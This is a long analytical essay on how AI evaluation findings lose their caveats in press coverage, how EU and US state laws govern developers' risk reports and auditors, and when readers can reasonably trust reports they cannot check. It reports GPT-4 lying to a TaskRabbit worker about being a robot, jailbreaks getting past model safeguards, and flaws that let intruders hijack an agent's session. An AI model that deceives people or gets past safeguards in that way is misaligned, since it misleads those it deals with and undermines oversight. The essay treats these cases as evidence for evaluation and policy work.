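A manager who had heard the presentation told the team running the mission that the engineers did not expect heat to burn through the wing. On 1 February, hot gas entered through the damaged panel as Columbia returned to Earth, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven people on board. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) reproduced the slide and concluded that a senior manager could easily read it without realising that it concerned a threat to the crew's lives.

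The engineers did not conceal the crucial fact, but they put it where a busy reader would see it last, under a reassuring title. A title such as "Foam is 640 times larger than anything we tested" would have been just as short and much harder to summarise as good news. It might not have saved the crew, because managers already regarded foam strikes as a maintenance problem and had dropped a request for pictures of the wing two days before the presentation.

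AI developers make a similar leap when they use results from short, simple tasks to reassure people about long, complicated ones. Anyone presenting such a test on a slide should state in the slide's title how far the real use goes beyond what the evaluator tested.

### GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA worker

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its documentation described a test by the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. The model contacted a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved. CAPTCHAs are puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was. It replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker then helped.

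The story spread as an account of an AI that had decided on its own to hire a person and deceive them. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell went through the evaluators' fuller description in *Did GPT-4 Hire and Then Lie to a Task Rabbit Worker to Solve a CAPTCHA?* (2023). A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and carried out the model's instructions on the website because the model could not browse it. OpenAI left these details out of its short version, so journalists who relied on that version did not have them. OpenAI did report the center's overall finding, that the GPT-4 versions it tested were ineffective at copying themselves and gathering resources without help, but most retellings left it out.

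The model did lie, and it made up the lie without help. The test was therefore reasonable evidence in 2023 that a language model could deceive someone to complete a task, but very weak evidence that it could plan and carry out such a scheme alone. Later models are far more capable of working alone, so readers can learn little about them from a corrected version of this story.

### Misreadings of the time horizon

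People often misunderstand what the hours in METR's time horizon measure, even though the unit makes it seem easy to understand. METR's first study of it, from March 2025, used tasks ranging from software steps that take a person a few seconds to research problems that take an expert eight hours, and drew a trend through six years of models.

According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, many readers took this trend as confirmation that AI that could replace most workers would arrive within five years. The article argues that the study showed little about such AI, beyond some evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. That evidence now looks weaker, since horizons have grown faster than the original trend. But the main objection still holds, because a trend on software tasks can't show by itself when AI could do most other jobs.

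Another mistake is to read the horizon as the time a model can keep working. AI Newspaper Today's *Claude Opus 4.6 Goes Exponential on METR Benchmark, Completing 14-Hour Human Tasks* gets this right in its title, but its text recommends the model to business customers as one that can "sustain coherent work over 14 hours". METR rejects this reading in its explanation of the measure, because the hours are how long the tasks take people, and a model may need far less time.

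The customers would also need to know that the model fails about half the tasks of that length. METR also publishes a much shorter horizon for an 80% success rate. In the first study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. When METR announced the 14-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, it gave a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours and called the measurement extremely noisy, because the model was near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. It later lowered the estimate to about 12 hours.

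### Three news reports of one estimate

METR's assessment of Anthropic is a good test of how the press handles qualifications because it contains so many. Zvi quotes its main conclusions in English, and uncutnews.ch reprinted its summary and list of limitations in German. The table shows what happened to ten of the qualifications in three reports: AP's story as published by ETV Bharat, and articles in The Indian Express and the Argentine news site Infobae. "Changed" means the report replaced METR's statement with a different one.

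| METR's qualification | AP, in ETV Bharat | The Indian Express | Infobae |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doubling is for well-specified tasks | Kept | Lost | Kept |
| The comparison is with March 2024 to October 2025 | Changed to "a year ago" | Changed to "a year ago", with a more exact quotation below | Kept |
| A factor nearer 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| Benchmark growth was 1.9 times as fast, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | Lost | Kept | Kept |
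| Other ways of analysing the scores gave 1.1 to 2.9 | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| The estimate could be too high or too low | Only "too high" kept | Lost | Kept |
| AI's share of the speed-up is a guess | Kept | Lost | Kept |
| METR saw no significant bottlenecks, but is not confident | Changed to "there were no" bottlenecks | Kept, under the label "No bottlenecks" | Kept |
| Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence | Only in a METR post shown beside the text | Kept | Kept |
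| METR's team disagreed among themselves | Lost | Lost | Partly kept, as doubts about the data |

Infobae kept eight of the ten qualifications, The Indian Express three and AP two. Infobae's article is the shortest, so lack of space can't explain the difference. AP devoted much of its article to Anthropic's coming share sale and its chief executive's call for a slowdown, which are newsworthy but don't help readers judge the estimate. Three reports are too few to draw conclusions about the press in general.

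The first sentence of all three reports gave the doubling but neither the range nor the type of task, so a reader who stopped there would have learned much the same from the best report as from the worst. AP (2026) supplied its first sentence to Scripps News as the preview text that appears in search results and shared links.

Copies of the same story also differed. NDTV's version of the AP text mentions "some internal disagreements and uncertainty among METR's team", but ETV Bharat's does not. Either AP revised the story or the outlets trimmed it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds a summary above the AP text, saying that Anthropic "is accelerating AI development twice as fast as last year". METR did not claim this. Thomas's French explainer, *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, uses the example of an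 imaginary index that used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30. The index's speed has doubled, but to accelerate twice as fast, its speed would have to increase at twice the previous rate.

Even careful writers made mistakes. Zvi gave METR's 1.3 and 3 as the ends of a confidence interval ("CI"), but these numbers were METR's judgement about what would not surprise it. METR had calculated a confidence interval only for the benchmark index. Infobae kept METR's warning that employees' reports of working 12 times as productively were very weak evidence, but changed an average of 12 to "up to 12" and "productive" to "fast". The second change matters because people can work much faster without a matching increase in the value of their work. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants reported that AI tools made them a median of 3 times faster but increased the value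 of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times.

None of the three reports mentioned that a member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, a fact relevant to METR's independence. METR disclosed the offer and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. The little-known site Bot Mutiny reported the offer, but its audience is much smaller than AP's.

### Keeping the qualification attached

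The simplest remedy is to put the most important qualification in the main sentence. METR's finding could read, "On well-specified tasks, Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the true factor could be nearer 1.3 or 3." An editor could still cut the second half, but would have to do it deliberately.

Adams and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran a trial with 312 health press releases from nine press offices. They suggested changes to some releases, chosen at random, so that the headline and main claim were only as strong as the evidence. When the team had suggested such changes, 56% of news headlines matched the evidence, compared with 52% when it had not. The difference was small, partly because press offices did not always adopt the suggestions and some wrote cautious headlines without them. When the team instead compared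 releases by their actual wording, 60% of news headlines matched the evidence if the release was cautious, and 32% if it was not. This comparison is less reliable, since offices that choose cautious wording may differ in other ways. Cautious headlines and claims did not reduce coverage, which should reassure evaluators who fear that careful wording will go unreported.

Some writers on AI already keep qualifications in or near their titles. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) specifies that benchmark progress sped up, and the line below the headline adds that the broader estimate is very uncertain. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, includes a warning about measurement in its title, but anyone who shortens the title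 after "rapidly" will lose the warning.

A warning offers less protection when it is in a separate sentence from the claim, even if it is prominent. Kwa (2026) began a METR note by stating that the conclusion was his own opinion, that others at METR disagreed, and that an AI model had checked the mathematics but no second person had. He then calculated that coding agents alone more than double what a researcher at Anthropic gets done, if the extra code is as good as the old. A reader can still quote the doubling without the condition or any of the warnings.

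Evaluators can also write the short version themselves. If news coverage follows press releases as closely as Sumner and colleagues found, whoever writes the first summary has a lot of influence over later ones. METR posted its findings on social media in a few sentences each, and its post on bottlenecks included the warning that it might have missed some. ETV Bharat's readers could see that post on the same page as AP's incorrect paraphrase. No trial seems to have tested whether evaluators' summaries are more accurate than developers'. The universities in Sumner's study were summarising their own research and still exaggerated about a third of it, so an evaluator that wants attention or donations might exaggerate too. A second person who did not work on the evaluation should compare the summary with the report.

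The third remedy is a right to correct. Corrections after publication help only partly. Walter and Tukachinsky's (2020) review of 32 experiments found that people still rely somewhat on false information after reading a correction. Many readers never see the correction. The evaluators' fuller account of the CAPTCHA test did not stop the simpler story from circulating.

Correcting a summary before publication would work better than correcting it afterwards. Evaluators could ask for a contract term that lets them read what a developer plans to write about their work, object to it, and publish their own wording if the developer won't change it. Developers already ask to see evaluators' drafts. An evaluator could check a paragraph in a system card in minutes. Journalists are rightly reluctant to let the subject of a story approve it, but they can read one sentence over the phone and ask whether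 it is correct.

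## Reporting to regulators and by government institutes

Journalists and customers have to rely on what a developer chooses to tell them, but a regulator can often demand more. A developer that gives a regulator false information risks a fine. Governments also test some models themselves, and the public then relies on the government's reports as well as the developer's.

By December 2026, the EU and three American states had passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to report on the dangers those models pose. California had also passed two laws about the people who audit AI systems. The table compares these laws with a federal bill and a voluntary White House accord.

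| Measure and its state in December 2026 | What it requires, and who receives it | What the public may not see | What follows a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice; enforceable since August 2026 | A detailed model report to the European Commission's AI Office | The full report; the public gets at most a summary | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
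| California SB 53; in force | Public summaries of risk assessments; summaries about internal use to the Office of Emergency Services | Trade secrets and security details; all the summaries about internal use | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act; in force from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services as regulator | Broadly as in California | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
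| Illinois SB 315; in force from 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Much the same as California, plus a yearly independent audit | Redacted parts of the audit report | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| California SB 813; signed in September 2026, with procedures due by 2028 | Yearly reports from state-designated verification organisations about their methods and funding | Trade secrets and security details | Possible loss of the designation |
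| California AB 1405; signed in September 2026, with a registry due by 2029 | A signed audit report to the audited company | Possibly the whole audit report | Removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general |
| Federal FRONTIER Act; a bill under revision | Model cards, independent audits and incident reports | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| White House accord; signed in September 2026 | An external auditor, with no set procedure | Whatever the companies withhold | No legal penalty |

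### Model reports in the European Union

The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers of those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show another way that it meets them.

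A developer that follows the Code sends the AI Office a model report, normally before it puts the model on the market. The report must explain why the developer considers the risk acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. For each relevant test, it must include the results and at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs. The AI Office can ask for more.

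Five random examples will usually reveal a common problem but not a rare one. If a model refused 35% of the questions in a biology test, five random answers would include at least one refusal 88% of the time (1 − 0.65^5). If a model cheated in 2% of its runs, five random runs would include a case of cheating less than 10% of the time.

The Code also calls for independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The developer attaches any available evaluator reports, as far as confidentiality allows, so officials can compare them with the developer's summary. Signatories publish only a summary for the public, and only if this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may cut commercially sensitive material from it.

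Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict a model's sale. It can fine a developer for refusing access or for answering a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Covering incomplete information matters because an honest company can hand over partial records by mistake, as OpenAI apparently did when METR and Redwood began investigating the Hugging Face attack.

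### Summaries in California and New York

California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main reporting duties fall on large developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year. According to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's unofficial copy of the law, a large developer that releases a new model must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report. The law encourages developers to follow best practice but doesn't require it, so a developer could probably meet the duty to summarise results with one sentence giving the model's score and the experts' score.

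SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. A false claim about a chatbot's effect on teenagers, for example, would fall outside SB 53, though other laws might cover it.

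Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Outsiders would otherwise learn very little about such models. But the summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and SB 53 gives the Office no power to demand the assessment behind a summary or to test the model.

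A developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and must keep the unredacted text for five years. The description gives readers part of what a good redaction summary would, but the developer writes it and need not disclose whether the conclusions depend on the missing passage.

SB 53 bans any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, and bans large developers from misstating how they follow their own safety frameworks. A statement is exempt if it was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless statement could still break the law. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists this exemption among the changes legislators made to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

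Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. A model deceiving its developer counts as an incident only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. A developer may therefore not have to file an incident report when a model repeatedly deceives people in an evaluation, and the state may learn of the deception only from the developer's summaries.

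Employees could fill some of these gaps. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage serious risks if they report a grave danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The list does not include external evaluators, so SB 53 does not protect a researcher who tells METR about a misleading report, though a more general whistleblower law may.

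New York's law is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. The earlier text had set them at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that the penalties cover both missing documents and prohibited statements.

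New York's regulator may be the more important difference. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the regulator's powers to make and enforce rules as broad. The regulator might use them to require details that California leaves to developers, such as the number of test runs. Large developers will also share the cost of administering their disclosures, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, so that work should not depend entirely on the state budget.

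### The audit in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. From 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law and assess their internal controls, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law has detailed requirements on conflicts of interest and publication.

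Such an audit mainly checks whether a developer did what it promised in its safety framework. It need not include new tests of the model. If a framework calls for a weak hacking test and the developer runs it properly, the auditor can truthfully report compliance. A reader who takes "passed its independent audit" to mean "safe" would then be mistaken.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version of the bill that the state Senate passed, gives more detail, though the final law may differ. The auditor would see unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the law. The developer could pay for the audit but could not tie the fee to the result, and neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other. It is unclear whether this ban would exclude an audit firm whose parent company sells services built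 on the developer's models.

In the Senate's version, the lead auditor signs a report that describes the methods, the kind of information reviewed, the people involved and their conflicts of interest, and any material failure to comply. This would give readers many of the facts about evaluators that earlier reports left out. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It also sends the redacted copy to the state. Even if officials ask for the report, the developer may make the permitted redactions, so the regulator could see less than the auditor the developer hired.

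Illinois also wants the summaries of test results in a machine-readable format to help people verify claims about models, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes. This would make it easier to compare a developer's statements across models and spot a warning that had disappeared, but it wouldn't supply a number that the developer never reported.

### California's rules for auditors

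California doesn't require audits of AI developers, but SB 813 and AB 1405 set rules for the auditors. Under SB 813, the state will have a process by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the scheme, calls it voluntary. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) confirms that no developer has to hire a designated organisation and that the state does not endorse the systems these organisations assess.

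Developers may still want such an audit for use in court. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that met the state's standards would be relevant evidence but would not settle the case. The state must also consider whether an organisation is free from control by the company it assesses. The organisation may accept payment at market rates, but not payment that depends on its findings. Every year, it must report changes in its funding that affect its independence, which would help readers notice growing reliance on one developer.

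AB 1405 goes further in one respect, because from 2029 only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers. According to the legislature's summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must give the company they audit a report with a signed and dated statement that they followed the law's rules. The public can report misconduct, and the state can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

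The bill's rule on jobs became weaker in the legislature. An earlier version barred auditors from working for an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor who hopes to be hired soon afterward has some reason to be lenient.

### Federal plans and the White House accord

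Congress had not passed a general law on these models by early December 2026. The main House bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 23 July with five co-sponsors from both parties. It would require model cards, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

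The original bill would also have stopped states from imposing new duties in these areas. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that on 19 November Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had introduced the bill with Obernolte, released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. She had not published the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version adds audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the new Congress but not the White House, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New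 Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic has been promoting a draft bill under which evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce, and any that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Under the state laws, outside findings reach officials mainly through documents the developer sends or publishes. With a direct report, the developer couldn't soften the worst findings before officials saw them. But the duty would cover only a few extreme dangers, and the bill would override some state laws.

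The White House accord has no comparable mechanisms. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and doesn't specify how the auditor should carry out a review. A company could apparently keep its promise by hiring a firm to question staff for two days, or by giving one unrestricted access to its systems for six months. In either case, the company could truthfully report that it has an external auditor under the accord.

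### Government institutes as evaluators

UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models themselves. Neither is a regulator or decides whether a model may go on sale. Governments fund both, so they don't depend on developers' fees, but like METR they need developers' goodwill to test unreleased models, because developers grant that access voluntarily.

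The institutes don't publish everything they find, and they sometimes leave out whose model they tested. In May 2024, UK AISI reported results for five leading models under colour names such as Red and Purple. The results showed that simple tricks could get past the models' safeguards, but customers could not tell which product to avoid. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 pooled results from more than 30 models. The institute has also published findings about named models, which are much more useful to someone deciding whether to use one.

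CAISI was more direct about Chinese models. In September 2025, it reported that AI agents built on one of DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as the American models it tested. CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, which promotes American industry, so readers may suspect that the comparison is biased towards American companies. But anyone can download DeepSeek's model and repeat the test, so this finding is easier to check than most.

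Some findings go to the developer first, because publishing a flaw before it is fixed would help criminals. OpenAI described in September 2025 how CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a person's behalf. Combined with another attack, the flaws let an intruder take over a user's session about half the time. CAISI told OpenAI privately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. But if the public hears mainly about flaws that developers have fixed, the published record will look better than the full record.

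System cards usually give an institute's work a paragraph or less, and the developer decides what goes in it. In an early example of how little can be reported, Anthropic announced an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024 and said that the British and American institutes had tested it before release, but gave none of their results. The announcement then gave Anthropic's own conclusion that the model needed no stronger safeguards.

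Four weeks later, the institutes reported that publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) had worked in most cases on the version they tested. They also warned readers not to treat the tests as a verdict on whether the model was safe. Anthropic's announcement was accurate, and the institutes may have wanted to publish their findings themselves. But during those four weeks, a reader could easily have assumed that two governments had examined the model and found nothing wrong.

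### Whether legal duties make reports more believable

A penalty gives a developer a reason to check a statement before making it. Even a small penalty can lead to a court case in which the attorney general obtains internal documents. But the American states' fines are tiny for the largest companies. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million, the amount of California's fine, in under 11 minutes. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover equals about 11 days of revenue for any company large enough that 3% exceeds the €15 million minimum. If that developer thought it had a 10% chance of being caught, its expected fine for one false statement would be $100,000 in California and the equivalent of $150 million in the EU. Lawsuits and lost customers could cost it far more than either state's fine.

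The chance of being caught depends on what the regulator can see. Suppose a developer tells California that its model deceived nobody in 300 test runs. An official who has only the summary can't tell whether the graders typically miss half of all deceptions. SB 53 makes the developer keep the unredacted version of a published document, but not the test logs behind it, so the evidence may be gone by the time anyone becomes suspicious. The Commission can check much more, because it can ask for more transcripts or test the model itself.

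Officials also need people and money to use such powers. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. At that price, ten investigations a year would cost $4 million, not including salaries. OpenAI gave METR the access as free credits, which METR used on a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. A regulator that accepted the same help would depend on the company it was investigating.

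Legal liability can also make reports less informative. A prosecutor can test the statement "the chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000" against internal estimates, but would struggle to prove that "the risk is very low" is false. Company lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer the vaguer sentence, and SB 53 allows it because the law bans misleading statements but does not require precise ones. The Code partly remedies this by requiring developers to state the conditions under which their reasoning would fail. New York's new office could adopt a similar requirement if its rulemaking powers allow it.

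## Deciding how far to believe a report you cannot check

Even a regulator that can fine a developer for false statements can't check everything the developer says, and a customer or board member can check almost none of it. They all have to decide how much to believe, partly from what they know about the people making the statements. Philosophers have asked when such trust is reasonable, and economists have studied what a listener can learn from someone who would rather keep some facts private.

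### Relying on experts without their evidence

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argues that a person can rationally believe something without evidence for it, as long as they have good reasons to think that somebody else has good reasons to believe it. For example, Hardwig believes that relativity physics is correct, although he lacks the mathematics to read the books that support it. If such beliefs were irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more, because each person could check a smaller share of what was known.

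Experts also depend on each other for results they cannot check. Hardwig describes a particle physics article with 99 authors, many of whom could not explain how the team arrived at a given number. Similarly, the person who signs an AI developer's risk report has probably not read the transcripts behind every score.

Relying on other people's word for a report you cannot check works only if the chain of people relying on each other ends with someone who has the evidence. A newspaper reader may rely on a journalist, who relies on a developer's press office, which relies on an external evaluator. If the evaluator accepted the developer's answer to a question it could not test, the reader is relying on the developer for that answer.

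Hardwig thinks a layperson should normally defer to experts, even when the layperson still finds an objection convincing after the experts have dismissed it. He allows exceptions if an expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, won't admit a mistake, or is protecting colleagues. He adds that these doubts about the person matter less among experts, who can test each other's arguments and will discover a colleague's bias. This safeguard is much weaker in AI evaluation, because other experts usually can't get the model, the questions or the data. So even a specialist reading a system card has to ask what interests its writers have, a question that matters less in open science.

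Hardwig (1991) described trust in experts as "at least partially blind". Goldman (2001) quotes this phrase in *Experts* and disputes it. He agrees that laypeople lack the expert's reasons, but he thinks they can have reasons of their own for trusting one expert more than another.

Hardwig also claims that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are not evidence for what the expert says. Almassi rejects this claim in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* but agrees that experts depend on each other. Almassi's position seems to fit evaluation reports better. If an evaluator flags dangerous models more often than safe ones, a flag is evidence of danger even to someone who has never seen the test, just as a smoke alarm is evidence of fire to someone who can't see the flames.

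### Whether a hearer needs a reason to trust

Philosophers disagree about whether to trust a speaker by default. C. A. J. Coady argued in *Testimony* (1992) that people are entitled to believe what others tell them unless they have a reason for doubt. Nobody has made enough observations of their own to establish that people are generally reliable, so requiring such proof would leave everyone knowing very little. Elizabeth Fricker replied in *Against Gullibility* (1994) that this makes hearers too easy to fool. She thinks hearers should always watch for signs that a speaker is insincere or doesn't know the subject, and believe only those who pass that check.

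Goldman doesn't settle the dispute, but he shows how quickly facts about a speaker can outweigh any default trust in what they say. Suppose someone in a parked car with their eyes closed hears a stranger describe the passing traffic. Believing the stranger seems reasonable until the listener opens their eyes and sees that the stranger is blindfolded.

Coady and Fricker would probably treat an AI developer's report about its own model in much the same way, because the reader already knows that the developer profits from a reassuring conclusion. They would differ more over a report from an evaluator the reader has never heard of. Coady would lean towards believing it provisionally, while Fricker would lean towards finding out who the evaluator is first. Fricker's advice seems safer here, since the reader can usually look up an evaluator in a few minutes and a mistake could have serious consequences.

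Philosophers also disagree about how testimony gives a hearer knowledge. On a common view, a speaker who knows something passes that knowledge to the hearer. Coliva's *Hinge trust* (2025), for example, treats the speaker's sincerity and knowledge as essential. Jennifer Lackey rejects the common view in *Learning from Words* (2008). She imagines a teacher who privately rejects evolution but teaches it accurately because that is her job. Her pupils still learn from her that evolution happened. Lackey concludes that a hearer depends on the reliability of the speaker's statements, not on the speaker's beliefs.

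Her argument suits documents that committees write and lawyers edit. A head of safety may sincerely believe that the tests found nothing, but that sincerity helps readers little if nobody checked the claim against the test logs. An employee who privately doubts the company's conclusion can still report the number of failures accurately. Readers should therefore care less about whether the signatory seems honest and more about how the claim got into the report and who could have corrected it.

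### What laypeople can find out about experts

Goldman considers a layperson who has to choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence that the layperson might have:

- the arguments that the experts give
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other experts think of their competence, including their formal qualifications
- their interests and biases
- their past record

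A layperson often can't judge an expert's argument directly, but Goldman thinks they can still learn from how two experts argue with each other. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that a well-coached speaker can create the same impression, which is a serious worry when a large company with a communications department is arguing with a small nonprofit.

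Most AI evaluations have no opposing expert. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closest, because METR lists its objections to individual claims. A reader who can't judge those objections can still notice that Anthropic improved its 2025 report after seeing METR's draft, which suggests that METR had found real problems. Readers also need no expertise to notice when a developer never said what result would have worried it.

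Agreement among experts is easy to overrate. Goldman shows this with a short calculation. Suppose expert X has stated a claim, and the layperson then learns that expert Y agrees. This should make the layperson more confident only if

P(Y agrees | X states the claim and it is true) > P(Y agrees | X states the claim and it is false).

If Y believes everything X says, Y will agree whether X is right or wrong, so Y's agreement adds no evidence that X is right. The same is true if Y agrees only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as the percentage is the same when X is right as when X is wrong. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y has some chance of noticing when X is wrong.

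Goldman describes two ways Y could have that chance. Y might investigate independently, as an evaluator does by running its own tests. Or Y might study X's reasons and look for faults. METR did this when it reviewed a section of Anthropic's risk report using only the report. A reviewer working this way could catch a bad argument but would probably miss a false number.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may assume experts are independent unless they have a reason to think otherwise. Goldman disagrees because people in the same field often influence each other or learn from the same third party. He seems right about AI evaluation, where a few dozen organisations share methods and get their models and records from the same developers. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén argues that experts, at least, should judge the evidence for themselves rather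 than rely on each other's word. Agreement among evaluators is stronger evidence for everyone else the more closely they follow that advice.

Formal qualifications offer little help so far. California's official schemes for auditors are still years away. Even established qualifications can mislead. Goldman cites a book by the psychologist Robyn Dawes that questions whether highly credentialed mental health professionals have real expertise. Goldman would also let proven experts vouch for the people they train, but few AI evaluators have been around long enough to prove themselves.

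Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the analyses funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of the gap may be because companies chose to fund studies of their more promising drugs. But a reader who knew only who had paid would still have been right to be more cautious about favourable company-funded results.

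Goldman also warns that a whole research community may exaggerate its findings to attract funding. Evaluators who depend on donors worried about AI could have a reason to sound alarming, but they also need access to developers' models, which gives them a reason to sound mild. A reader can't assume that these pressures cancel out.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of all. A layperson in 2000 could not have checked a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right must know something others don't. Correct predictions count for more when there were many possible answers, because a lucky guess is less likely.

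Developers' central safety claims rarely allow such a check. Suppose a developer says each new model carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe, but the true risk is 1 in 50. The chance that ten models in a row cause no catastrophe would be 82% (0.98^10), compared with 99% if the developer were right (0.999^10). Ten releases without a catastrophe would therefore do little to show whether the estimate was accurate or twenty times too low.

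Smaller predictions make a better track record. If a developer forecasts that its next model will score between 60% and 65% on a virology test, readers can check the forecast within months. The STREAM standard already includes a request for developers' forecasts, so an outsider could collect them and compare them with later results. METR's corrections, such as the one to GPT-5.4's time horizon, also belong in its track record. They show that its first figures can be badly wrong and that it looks for its own errors.

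### What a clean report does to a probability

A recipient who has to act can't simply withhold judgement. Probability offers a way to work out how much a report should change the recipient's mind. Suppose a regulator considers 1,000 models and expects 200 of them (20%) to be dangerous. An evaluator flags 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. It therefore flags 160 dangerous and 40 safe models, and gives clean reports to the other 40 dangerous and 760 safe ones. The chance that a model with a clean report is dangerous is

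40 / (40 + 760) = 5%.

The clean report lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to 5%, but one in 20 models with such a report is still dangerous. If the evaluator caught only 40% of dangerous models, perhaps because it had too little time to bring out their abilities, the probability after a clean report would be about 14%.

Suppose a second evaluator with the same error rates independently tests the 800 models that got clean reports. It misses 8 of the 40 dangerous ones and clears 722 of the 760 safe ones, so the risk falls to 8/730, or about 1%. If the second report only repeats the first, all 40 dangerous models get a second clean report and the risk stays at 5%.

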